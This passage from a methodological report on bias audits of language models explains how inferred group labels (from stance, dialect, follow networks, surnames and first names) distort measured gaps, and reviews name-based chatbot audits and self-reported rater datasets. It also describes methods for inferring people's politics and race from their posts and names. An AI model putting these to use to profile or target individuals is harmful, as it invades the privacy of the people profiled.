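Auditors should not assume that confidence is equally informative for other traits and models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. DeepSeek V4 attributed it to an adult in 90% of trials, and its average stated confidence across the three answers was 88%. Claude Fable 5 attributed it correctly in 33 of 36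 trials, with lower average confidence. For five of the six models, higher confidence did not go with more correct answers. Three texts chosen to defy a stereotype cannot give a general error rate, but they show that a model can report high confidence for the wrong reason.

### When the same words supply the label and the outcome

Labelling people by the same text that the audit scores can make the labelling errors differential, as with the angry liberals in the earlier example. Properties of a text other than tone can also cause this.

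The distortion is easiest to see when a labeller infers ideology from stance. Suppose 80% of liberals and 30% of conservatives support abortion rights, and a model supports them in 70% of its answers. The model is 0.1 away from liberals and 0.4 away from conservatives. If the labeller treats every post in favour of abortion rights as liberal and every post against them as conservative, support becomes 100% in one group and 0% in the other, and the distances become 0.3 and 0.7. The model now looks further from both groups than it is, and its apparent lean toward liberals, measured as the difference between the two distances, grows from 0.3 to 0.4.

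When models label text, dialect can produce a gap between groups even if their messages have the same content. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, had 19 models judge pairs of messages with the same content, one in Standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English. On average, the models called the vernacular version toxic 9 percentage points more often and angry 15 points more often. The direction was the same in 18 of the 19 models for toxicity and in all 19 for anger.

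In a hypothetical audit, 1,000 Black and 1,000 White writers produce equally toxic posts. Half of the Black writers use the vernacular, and everyone else uses Standard English. The toxicity rater flags 10% of Standard English posts and 19% of vernacular ones. With correct race labels, the measured rates are 14.5% for Black writers and 10% for White writers, a false gap of 4.5 points caused entirely by the rater. If the auditor infers race from dialect, the 500 Black writers who use Standard English are counted as White. The rates become 19% and 10%, and the false gap doubles to 9 points.

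Labelling people from one set of posts and scoring another reduces the link between label and outcome that comes from using the same text for both. For example, an auditor could infer a person's politics from posts about taxes and measure tone in posts about films. But people's dialect and temper carry over between subjects, so some of the link will remain.

### When a model's stereotypes define the group

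When language models assign the labels, their learned associations about what conservatives or women are like partly determine who is included in the benchmark group. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared where models and human respondents placed the American parties on political scales. The models' answers had some basis in fact but tended to be more polarised than the respondents'.

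Suppose half of all Republican writers are at 5 on a seven-point scale for some issue and half are at 7, so their average is 6. A labeller that associates Republicans with 7 labels only the second half as Republican. A model that stereotypes Republicans by always answering 7 when it writes as one then perfectly matches a benchmark built from those labels, while a model that reproduces the real mix of 5s and 7s looks too moderate. Keeping only the texts labelled with most confidence would probably make this worse, because those tend to be the texts that best fit the stereotype.

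The same can happen with gender. *DAIQ* (2025) tested whether models guess a writer's gender from questions that don't reveal it, and found that they relied on cues such as profession and tone. A labeller that assumes nurses are women would put male nurses in the women's group, so an audit of career advice would partly compare professions instead of genders.

Törnberg argues that the usual check, which compares the model's labels with human labels on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal these errors. Törnberg also argues that switching to another model will not reliably remove them, because the 19 models came from nine organisations and mostly erred in the same direction.

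Inferring labels from writing also poses a risk to the people being studied. Lee and colleagues warn that anyone can use the same method to work out people's politics from posts about other subjects and then target them with tailored political messages. Even people who are careful about their privacy may not realise that a comment about cars or music can reveal their politics.

### From politicians to ordinary users

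Published accuracy figures for online labels mostly come from people who are easy to label. Cohen and Ruths trained and tested the same type of classifier on three sets of Twitter users, using distinctive words, phrases and hashtags, along with measures of activity such as how often people retweeted. It correctly labeled 91% of politicians, 84% of people who declared their politics in their profile, and 68% of ordinary users. If the political groups within each set are equal in size and mislabeled at the same rate, those figures give attenuation factors of 0.82, 0.68 and 0.36.

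Even the 68% applies only to users whose party was unusually easy to infer from their tweets. Cohen and Ruths began with 10,000 American users whose profiles mentioned no party. They looked for tweets with political hashtags that both parties used about equally, since one-sided hashtags would have favoured strong partisans. Five paid workers then read up to ten of these tweets per user, and the researchers kept a user only if at least three workers agreed on a party. About 3% of the 10,000 users remained, and nobody knows how well the classifier would do on the rest.

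Ordinary users are harder to classify than politicians because ordinary Democrats and Republicans write about much the same topics. The topics typical of each party overlapped by 61% among ordinary users, compared with 37% among politicians.

Classifiers also lost accuracy when Cohen and Ruths applied them to a different kind of user than the kind they were trained on. In their table, accuracy in these tests ranged from 54% to 72%, and a classifier trained on politicians was right for 66% of ordinary users. Their text gives 11% for that last case, which is probably a mistake, because with only two parties, swapping the classifier's answers would make it right 89% of the time.

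### Eight signals compared on the same people

*Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) found that published accuracies for predicting Twitter users' party ranged from 66% to 97%. The studies tested different people, so these figures don't establish which method is best. The accuracy of one text-based method ranged from 62.5% to 97.2%, depending on which users were tested.

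To compare the signals fairly, Pelrine and colleagues collected eight of them for the same users: the text of their tweets, their retweets, quotes, mentions, hashtags and likes, the accounts they followed and the accounts that followed them. They started with about 20 million people who had tweeted about the 2020 American election and sampled 20,000 whose profiles contained a word such as "conservative", "trump", "progressive" or "biden". They could retrieve data for 14,112 of them.

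Political science students read about 2,000 of the profiles and assigned each a party. The researchers trained a classifier on these judgements, and it labelled the remaining profiles with about 96% accuracy. They then tested how well each method could recover a user's party without using the profile.

Several of the methods use label propagation, which starts from users with a label and spreads it along their connections. Someone who mostly retweets Democrats is labeled a Democrat, and that label then influences the labels of the people connected to them. The table compares label propagation with a fine-tuned language model, RoBERTa-base, and with Barberá's model of whom people follow.

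| Signal and method | Accuracy, users with every signal | Accuracy, all users with this signal | Coverage | Users downloaded per 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet text, RoBERTa-base | 97.5% | 95.7% | 100% | 343 |
| Retweets, label propagation | 97.2% | 95.7% | 91.2% | 343 |
| Quotes, label propagation | 95.7% | 94.7% | 80.4% | 343 |
| Hashtags, label propagation | 92.6% | 90.4% | 74.9% | 343 |
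| Mentions, label propagation | 91.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% | 343 |
| Likes, label propagation | 95.7% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 3 |
| Accounts followed, label propagation | 96.5% | 94.8% | 93.8% | 15 |
| Accounts followed, Barberá's model | 96.4% | 94.6% | 92.7% | 15 |
| Followers, label propagation | 96.1% | 94.7% | 82.2% | 14 |

The best methods are so close in accuracy that the time they take matters more. At the speeds Twitter allowed at the time, downloading the tweets of 14,000 users would have taken about 10 hours, their follow lists about 10 days and their likes about 6 weeks. Twitter has since changed its access rules, but these differences explain why the researchers recommend retweets as a first choice. After the download, label propagation on retweets took one second, while fine-tuning the text models took between 6.5 and 15.5 hours.

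All these accuracies are higher than an auditor should expect for other users. People who put "conservative" or "biden" in their profile are more open about their politics than most, and probably more consistent in whom they follow and retweet. The sample also leaves out independents and people uninterested in politics. Coverage is also likely to be lower for other users. Barberá's model could score 93% of the users in this sample, but Wojcieszak and colleagues could score only 13% of randomly chosen users.

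The choice of users may also explain why labels transferred better here than in Cohen and Ruths's study. Pelrine and colleagues trained some methods on politicians and tested them on the public. Accuracy was still about 96% with retweets, but fell to 68% with quotes and 58% with mentions. Politicians often quote their opponents to attack them, so a quote is a poor sign of agreement.

In Canada, the researchers had to assign each user to one of five parties with less data about each user, and their best method was right 76.5% of the time. Merging the parties into left and right raised one method's accuracy from 76% to 87%.

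### Networks and words together

*Enhancing joint ideal point estimation strategies with Twitter social networks* (Shen, Bail and Volfovsky, 2026) combined follows with text. It used 933 prominent accounts, including politicians, journalists and commentators, and 1,176 ordinary users who had reported their party in a 2017 experiment. Self-reported party is a better reference label than a profile keyword because it includes people who never mention their politics online.

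By 2022, 335 of the ordinary users had closed or restricted their accounts, and another 137 followed too few prominent accounts to get a score. That left 704 people, or 60%. Those who dropped out had been less active on Twitter.

Positions estimated from follows alone contradicted the reported party for 18% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans. If these shares apply to the 704 users, about 85% had the right label and the attenuation factor was about 0.67. Most of the mislabelled people had described themselves as moderate or weak supporters of their party.

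Follows became a less reliable sign of ideology over time. Between 2015 and 2022, the estimated positions of Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton moved about halfway to the centre. The researchers suspect this happened because the politicians gained followers with more varied views, not because the politicians' own views changed. Many studies still use the 2015 positions to score ordinary users. When Shen and colleagues used the 2022 positions instead, some Democrats whom the old scores had placed on the right moved to the left.

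The combined method measures how similar each pair of users is in the accounts they follow and in the words they use, puts the two measures on a common scale, and adds them:

combined similarity = similarity in follows + λ × similarity in words

The researchers set λ, the weight given to words, to 1. Setting it to 0 would leave only the follow network. They then extracted the main left-right pattern from the similarities and used it to place each person. Among the prominent accounts, combining follows and words separated Democrats from Republicans more clearly than either did alone, and it put independents near the centre.

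A method can separate two groups more clearly and still put some people in the wrong one. Adding words to the method also makes differential error likely in an audit of writing. The words that most distinguished the extreme accounts included "FBI", "FOX" and "Hunter", while moderates more often wrote "veterans", "bipartisan" and "infrastructure". Follow-based labels, though less accurate, may therefore be safer for such an audit.

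### Accuracy depends on who was tested

The table lists the main figures for online political labels, including some from earlier sections. The F1 scores are close to the percentage of correct labels when the groups are balanced, but the two measures are not the same.

| Signal | Reference label | People tested | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, hashtags and activity (Cohen and Ruths) | Official party | 397 politicians | 91% | Not reported |
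| The same | Statement in profile | 1,837 declared partisans | 84% | Not reported |
| The same | Workers' reading of tweets | 262 ordinary users | 68% | Tested on about 3% of 10,000 users |
| One text, read by GPT-4o (Lee and colleagues) | Party named in profile | Debate.org members | F1 of 0.65 | 96% of texts |
| Many texts, read by GPT-4o (Lee and colleagues) | Activity in partisan forums | Reddit users | F1 of 0.85 | Not reported |
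| Links, extended with a text classifier (Rao and colleagues) | Follow-based labels | People tweeting about abortion | 81–83% agreement | All users |
| Follows, Barberá's model | Party registration | About 42,000 Twitter users | 78% | 13% of random users in a separate study |
| Follows, Barberá's model (Pelrine and colleagues) | Profile, read by hand | Users with partisan profiles | 95% | 93% |
| Retweets (Pelrine and colleagues) | Profile, read by hand | Users with partisan profiles | 96% | 91% |
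| Follows (Shen and colleagues) | Party reported in a survey | 704 experiment participants | About 85% | 60% of the original 1,176 |

The rows cannot be used to rank the signals, because the people and the reference labels differ between rows. Accuracy ranges from 78% to 95% for follows alone, and from 68% to 91% for the same text classifier. An accuracy figure therefore holds only for people like those in the test.

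Using an accuracy figure from the wrong population can distort an audit's results. Suppose an auditor using follow-based labels measures a gap of 5 points between two groups of equal size and wants to correct for the shrinkage caused by random labeling errors. The corrected gap is 5.6 points if the labels are 95% accurate, but 8.9 points if they are 78% accurate. Pelrine and colleagues measured the 95% on people with partisan profiles, so it is the wrong figure for an audit of ordinary users.

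## Names and addresses as stand-ins for race and gender

Auditors infer race and gender mainly from names and addresses. Banks, insurers and hospitals hold these for almost everyone they serve, so they can cover many more people than political links or follows.

### Why race is seldom on record

Many organisations never ask people their race. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, explain that American health plans do not know most members' race because the data is expensive to collect and some people fear discrimination if they reveal it. Lenders may ask mortgage applicants their race, but they are banned from asking applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans.

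The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, used inferred race in a case against Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers, and the bank settled for $98 million. Critics doubted that such guesses could support penalties of that size. Insurance regulators are now considering similar tests, as Xin and colleagues describe. A 2023 draft rule in Colorado would have life insurers infer applicants' race every year and check for racial gaps in approvals and premiums. New York's 2024 guidance does not expect insurers to collect data on race for such checks, and lets them use race "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies".

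European Union law gives special protection to data on racial or ethnic origin and political opinions, but not to data on gender. Anyone who records users' race or party therefore needs a specific legal ground. For bias testing, the EU AI Act at first provided such a ground only to providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and only for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that rule with a new Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and organisations that deploy AI systems. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

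The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* lets a company process this data only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The company must not share the data with other parties and must delete it after correcting the bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the European Commission had proposed the weaker test of "necessary". The newly covered companies have no duty to look for bias. The duties of high-risk providers now start in December 2027 or August 2028.

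Under these conditions, a company that could answer its question with invented users would struggle to justify recording anyone's real race. If it wants to know how well a model serves its actual users, evidence that inferring their race distorts the results would help it justify asking them their race. Under this article, it could not pass their answers to an outside auditor. Inferring race from surnames may not avoid the rules, because a list of people's probable ethnic origins is arguably sensitive data too.

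### From a surname and a place to a probability

The best-known method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers developed in 2008 and 2009 to study health care. It combines two figures from the census: how people with a given surname divide by race, and what share of each racial group lives in a given place. By the rules of probability,

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race, surname) / P(place | surname)

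The denominator is the same for every race, so it does not affect how the races compare. BISG also assumes that within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. P(place | race, surname) then becomes P(place | race), which gives

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, the auditor calculates this product for every race and divides each product by the sum of them all.

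Suppose people with a certain surname are split evenly between two groups, and a town is home to 0.02% of group 1 and 0.005% of group 2. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the fraction of that group living in the town gives 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001 for group 1 and 0.5 × 0.00005 = 0.000025 for group 2. The first product is 80% of the total, so a resident with this surname has an 80% chance of belonging to group 1. Counting people gives the same answer. If 100,000 people have the surname, the town should have about 10 of them from group 1 and 2.5 from group 2.

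The second factor is the share of the group that lives in the town, which is easy to confuse with the group's share of the town's population. If group 1 has 40 million members and group 2 has 200 million, the town has 8,000 residents from group 1 and 10,000 from group 2. Group 1 is a minority there, but a resident with this surname still has an 80% chance of belonging to it. An auditor who multiplied by each group's share of the town's population would get 44%, because this counts the sizes of the groups twice when the surname figure already reflects them.

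A variant called Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) also multiplies each product by the share of that racial group with the person's first name. If 0.1% of group 1 and 0.4% of group 2 have the name, odds of 4 to 1 in favor of group 1 become even, and the probability that the person belongs to group 1 falls from 80% to 50%.

Both methods assume that surname and place are unrelated within a racial group, which is doubtful because relatives with the same surname often live near each other. BIFSG also assumes that first names are unrelated to surname and place within a group, which fails if, for example, Black parents in wealthy suburbs choose different names from Black parents elsewhere. An auditor still has to decide whether to use the probabilities as weights or convert them into labels, with the trade-offs described earlier.

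A first name is often enough to infer gender. The US Social Security Administration's records show how many girls and boys received each name, and the share of girls serves as the probability that someone with the name is a woman. The method works poorly for names that parents give to both girls and boys, and it has no category for people who are neither men nor women.

### Errors that follow the neighbourhood

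In the North Carolina insurance study, Xin and colleagues used BIFSG and labelled each voter with the most likely group. About 81% of the labels matched the race that voters had reported, but accuracy differed greatly between groups:

| Group | Members who got the right label | Labels that were right | Gap by reported race | Gap from mixing alone | Gap by inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
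| White | 91% | 86% | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Black | 65% | 74% | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | 79% | 74% | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | 57% | 67% | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Other | 13% | 20% | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Each gap is the extra monthly premium compared with that of White voters. The premiums were for the same standard driver with a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord, so racial gaps could arise only from differences in address, age and gender.

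The mixing column isolates the effect of wrong labels when they are unrelated to prices. For each label, a regression, the usual statistical tool for such comparisons, estimates a weighted average of the true group effects, which extends the earlier two-group formula to any number of groups:

estimate for a label = sum over groups of (group's share of the people with that label × group's true effect)

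Only 20% of the voters labelled Other belonged to that group. Another 35% were White, 27% Black, 11% Asian and 7% Hispanic, and the weighted average of their true gaps is $1.70. Among those labelled White, 11% were Black and a few came from the other groups, which raises the baseline by $0.37. Subtracting that from $1.70 gives the $1.33 in the table.

Mixing can also produce a false gap, as with the moderates in the earlier example. If voters in the Other group had paid the same as White voters, these labels would still have shown a gap of $0.87, because so many people labelled Other were really Black, Asian or Hispanic.

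With the actual premiums, Hispanic voters had the largest gap by reported race, but Black voters had the largest gap by inferred race. Adjusting for age, gender, and local levels of income, poverty and unemployment brought the gaps by inferred race to within 6 cents of the gaps by reported race for Asian and Hispanic voters, but not for Black voters.

The size of the errors depended on where people lived. In each of the 100 ZIP codes, the method labelled on average 541 too few voters Black and 698 too many White. But for every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the number expected from their overall share, the number of Black labels rose by about 122. The method therefore tended to undercount Black voters in mostly White areas and could overcount them in heavily Black ones. For White voters, the corresponding rise was about 118. Taking local income, poverty and unemployment into account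 lowered these figures to about 118 and 113, so part of the pattern reflects how rich or poor an area is. (The paper defines the error as true minus labelled voters, but its results match its own totals only if the error is labelled minus true.)

In an audit of a bank's chatbot, such errors would make people from heavily Black areas too large a share of the customers labelled Black. If the chatbot gives worse answers about those areas, the audit will exaggerate the racial gap, as happened with the mortgage data.

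Xin and colleagues prove that mislabelling must shrink the measured overall spread between groups if the errors are balanced, with as many people mislabelled from one group to another as the reverse. They describe the errors between Black and White voters as comparatively balanced. But the method labelled 140,072 Black voters as White and 82,036 White voters as Black, so the proof does not strictly apply to their data. Kallus and colleagues show more generally that, without strong assumptions, names and places can only narrow the estimate of a racial gap to a range.

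### Guessing a person's group and showing a model a name

Auditors also show names to a model without guessing anyone's group, as in the library audit described earlier. This method suits chatbot audits because a name is often the only clue to a user's race or gender.

The two uses require different information. To guess a real person's race, an auditor needs to know what share of people with the name belong to each group. To find out how a model treats a group as a whole, the auditor needs to know how it treats each name and how common the name is within the group:

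group's average treatment = sum over names of (share of the group with that name × model's treatment of that name)

A model's reaction to a name reveals little about how the model treats Black users in general if few Black people have that name, even when the name is a very good guide to race. For example, 95% of people with a certain name might be Black, but only one Black person in 5,000 might have it.

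*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate in hiring, lending and medical triage, treats its lists of names as a rough signal of how others perceive a person, not as a measure of the person's group. It also warns that Hispanic names do not isolate race.

### What name audits of chatbots have found

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested ChatGPT by varying the user's name. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers chose 30 names from Social Security records to represent men and women. For Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men and women, they used 320 names from an earlier study of simulated hiring. They took the opening messages of real chats, drew two random names from each group for every message, and had the models answer as if each name were the user's.

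GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers without knowing which name had produced which. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Some pairs look stereotyped by chance. If a model suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name, a quarter of random pairs will have education for the woman and engineering for the man. Another quarter will have the reverse, so the researchers subtracted one from the other:

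net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs

In this example, the net rate is zero.

Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. In random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Requests for a story had the highest rates, above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and below 1% for the others. Before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the biases were roughly 3 to 12 times as large.

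Rates of racial stereotypes were generally lower, but the evidence is weaker. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of human raters at 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of answers to Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. A low rate for Hispanic names could therefore mean that GPT-4o missed stereotypes people would have noticed. Rates of gender stereotypes were roughly twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the user's custom instructions.

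The messages were identical, so the audit could not capture differences in what groups ask or how they write. One such difference is dialect, which changed the models' judgements in Törnberg's tests.

Two audits from 2026 found little reaction to names in higher-stakes decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models descriptions of patients in pain and varied their race and sex, either stating them or using one of two names per group. They expected names to reveal bias that explicit labels hide, because training teaches models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. But after they corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference from White male patients remained in either a first study of four models or a second of 17. The few differences that remained when they corrected within each model separately favoured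 Black patients. The first study doesn't show that the models prescribed equally, because it could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested names in hiring, lending and medical triage. According to Young and Matthews's summary, none of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as changing the names.

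Models can also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews cite a clinical AI agent that chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs. If changing the patient's name altered 9% of such an agent's decisions, nearly all of those changes could be random variation. Young and Matthews therefore recommend first measuring how often answers vary across identical runs, and using several names per group.

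Using more names per group makes an audit more reliable because a model may react to something peculiar to one name. Suppose a model's approval rates for names within the same group have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With one name per group, the choice of names alone gives the measured gap between two groups a standard error of 4.2 points. This falls to 3.0 points with two names per group and 0.6 with 50. Asking more questions with the same names does not reduce this error.

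### Typical names and everyone else

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used three separate lists of names, taking from each list the 50 names most strongly associated with each of four groups (Black men, Black women, White men and White women). They added the names to requests for health, salary and legal advice, then compared the effect of names with the effects of dialect, earlier chats by members of the group, and a direct statement of the user's identity.

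Even the most typically Black names usually did not lead the models to identify a user as Black. Asked for the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 9% to 36% of prompts with such a name, depending on the list of names, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for 5% to 11%. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, both models identified the user as Black more than 99% of the time. They would probably identify users with less typical names as Black even less often.

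An audit that uses only names strongly associated with a group can greatly overstate the average effect on that group if most members have other names. Suppose 10% of Black users have names that lead a model to suggest a salary $1,000 lower, while the names of the other 90% make no difference. An audit using only those 10% of names would find a gap of $1,000, but the average gap for Black users is $100. The larger figure is still useful because it shows how the model treats some real users.

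A name-based audit can also understate bias. Tonneau and colleagues found that the race a model inferred usually predicted its answers better than the race the cue was meant to signal. A model that shows no bias when given only a name may still treat users differently if the rest of the conversation reveals their race.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions. About a third of the time, a single cue gave a different direction from the majority of cues. This was rare for names but common for dialect and earlier chats.

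The choice of name list mattered little, since the models' reactions to the three lists correlated at about 0.99 even though the lists shared few names. Reactions to Black and White names were almost as similar, which suggests that most of the effect came from including a name at all.

### Other things a name signals

A name can also suggest age, class, religion or nationality. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked five small models which of two American first names better fitted a sentence, such as one about a 20th high school reunion. The order in which the names appeared had the largest effect, followed by the name's gender, the decade in which it was popular, how common it was and, last, its association with race. The task is artificial, but the result shows how an audit that compares a rare Black name with a common White one could report racial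 bias when the model only favours common names.

Class is harder to separate from race, because names associated with different racial groups often suggest different social backgrounds. Suppose a model's salary suggestions don't depend on race but are $1,000 lower for names that sound working-class. If 60% of the Black names and 20% of the White names on the auditor's list sound working-class, the auditor will measure an average racial gap of $400.

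Auditors can reduce this problem by asking people what race and class each name suggests, then choosing names that match on class. Tonneau and colleagues recommend checking what else a cue signals, using several kinds of cue, and reporting the results for each separately. Auditors have to repeat the checks for each country, because most of these name lists come from American records and the same name may suggest a different group elsewhere.

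Names can signal class as well as race, and whether that is a flaw in an audit depends on what the auditor wants to know. If a model suggests a lower salary to a Black woman because her name sounds working-class, she is still worse off, and the audit correctly describes how the model treats people with her name. But the audit can't show that race was the reason, which matters to a developer trying to fix the bias. Comparing only names that suggest the same class makes the cause clearer, but it may exclude many of the names that Black users have.

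## Groups people assign themselves to

Self-report is the usual reference label for checking group labels inferred from names, links or follows. For some groups, identifying as a member is nearly the same as being one. For example, party identification is defined by how a person sees herself, so someone who considers herself a Democrat counts as one whatever news she shares. Self-report also covers people who never post about politics. Because everyone answers the same questions, its errors are less likely to correlate with the audited outcome than errors in a label inferred from the audited text.

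A self-reported label is better evidence of how a person identifies than of things it only hints at, such as their position on taxes or the race strangers take them to be. Even for identity, the label depends on which options the questionnaire offers, who is willing to answer and whether anyone gains by lying.

### Datasets in which raters describe themselves

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides safety ratings of conversations in which testers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the more balanced part of the dataset, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for ten raters in each of the 12 combinations of three age groups and four racial groups. They later dropped 19 raters for low-quality work, which left 104. Raters reported their race, gender and age on an optional form after they finished.

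Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed these ratings together with those from the other part of the dataset, 252 raters in all. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answered cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Because the groups are so small, the 95% confidence interval for the 34-point difference runs from about 7 to 61 points, and the researchers had picked the conversation as an illustration. Across all the conversations, race alone made no clear difference, but some combinations of race and gender did. East Asian women were, by the model's estimate, a little under half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, though the pool contained only 24 East Asian raters of either sex.

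For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In late 2023, the participants answered a survey about themselves, then chatted with language models on topics they chose and rated the replies. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ topics more often than men, and Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants. Of the links between identity and topic that the researchers tested, 11% were statistically significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1%.

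The groups also ranked the 21 models differently. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. However, rankings from random samples of 100 participants were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly, so a shift of a few places in a small group may be due to chance.

The largest of these datasets is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected at Meta and describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who together chose their favourite of four replies 233,319 times.

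| Dataset | Who rated | How people got their group label | Size of some groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, balanced part (Aroyo and colleagues) | 104 Americans | Optional form after the task | 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian, 13 multiracial |
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | 1,500 Prolific workers born in 75 countries | Survey before the chats, with ethnicity and religion in their own words | Quotas of at least 300 each for the US and UK |
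| Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | 3,603 annotators in five countries | Ethnic categories that differ by country | In the US: 339 White, 80 Black, 62 Asian, 50 Hispanic, 123 undisclosed |

Zhang and colleagues compared the five countries in a separate survey of 15,000 people. Preferences, such as for traditional or secular replies, varied widely within each country but were distributed similarly across countries. The researchers suspect the countries were similar because the prompts concerned everyday matters such as travel and writing. For such requests, a user's country would be a poor guide to which reply the user wants.

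Newer work is mixed. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which introduces the HUMAINE framework, again recruits representative samples, so far in the United States and Britain. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten annotators judged the better course of action in each of many scenarios, and their answers were consistent across all recorded demographic groups. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that models were least similar to men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa when each model's profile was built from three datasets other than the one those raters had worked on. When the profiles were built from the raters' own dataset, which allows a more direct comparison, the pattern varied from model to model.

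### Categories and blanks

An auditor can compare only the groups that people were asked about. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) lists a dataset of toxicity ratings that records political affiliation and the importance of religion, and a politeness dataset that records only age, education, gender, occupation and race.

The options people can choose from matter as much as the question they are asked. Zhang and colleagues had little official data on ethnicity in France and Italy, so they divided French annotators into immigrants and non-immigrants, and Italian ones into Italians and foreign nationals. A Black annotator born in Paris counts as a non-immigrant, so auditors can't use this label to check how well a model serves Black French people. Kirk and colleagues avoided a fixed list by letting people describe their own ethnicity and religion, but they then had to sort the descriptions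 by hand, so the researchers chose each participant's category.

People who fit none of the main categories can be counted under a label they did not choose. Aroyo and colleagues list 66 of the 173 raters in the larger part of DICES as multiracial, with no column for missing answers. Homan and colleagues, whose pool is largely the same people plus the 104 from the balanced part, count only 11 multiracial raters, along with 10 Indigenous raters, 7 others and 44 who gave no race. These figures roughly agree if the "multiracial" column in the first count includes everyone outside the four main groups, even people who never answered. In that case, an auditor who took the label literally would compare a model with a "multiracial" group most of whose members had not called themselves multiracial.

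The "other" group is also mixed. Of its seven raters, four had Middle Eastern or North African backgrounds, two preferred not to say and one chose "other". Their estimated odds of rating a conversation as something other than safe were 2.6 times those of White raters. This is one of the clearest racial differences in the analysis, but the group exists only because the researchers merged small categories to protect raters' anonymity.

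Multiracial people are harder to label because no single racial category fits them. In the balanced part of DICES, 13 multiracial raters fell outside the four racial groups the researchers had planned for, and they agreed with one another less than White raters did. An auditor can leave multiracial people out, treat them as a separate group, or count each person in every group they name. The last option keeps people with one Black parent in the Black group, for example, but it makes the groups overlap.

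Blank answers cause selection bias if the people who withhold their group differ from those who state it. In the American part of Community Alignment, 123 annotators (18.3%) preferred not to give their ethnicity, more than chose any category except White. If a fifth of them were Black, the labelled group of 80 Black annotators would leave out about 25 others, or 24% of the true total. If those 25 scored 10 points lower on some measure than the labelled 80, the labelled group's average would be 2.4 points too high.

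### Leaners and conservatives with liberal positions

Political questions leave even more people without a label. Of the American annotators in Community Alignment, 33% placed themselves on the left, 17% on the right and 25% in the centre. Another 18% chose "I don't think of myself in this way" and 8% preferred not to say. In Italy, 49% gave one of those last two answers.

An audit can label many independents by the party they lean toward. In the Gallup figures given earlier, leaners make up 43% of Democrats and Democratic leaners combined, and 36% of Republicans and Republican leaners combined. Including them can therefore change an audit's result even if everyone answers truthfully.

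Suppose declared Democrats give a model an average rating of 70 and declared Republicans give it 30, a gap of 40 points. If leaners on each side are 10 points closer to the middle, including them changes the averages to 65.7 and 33.6 and narrows the gap to 32. An auditor who compares two studies should first check whether both included leaners.

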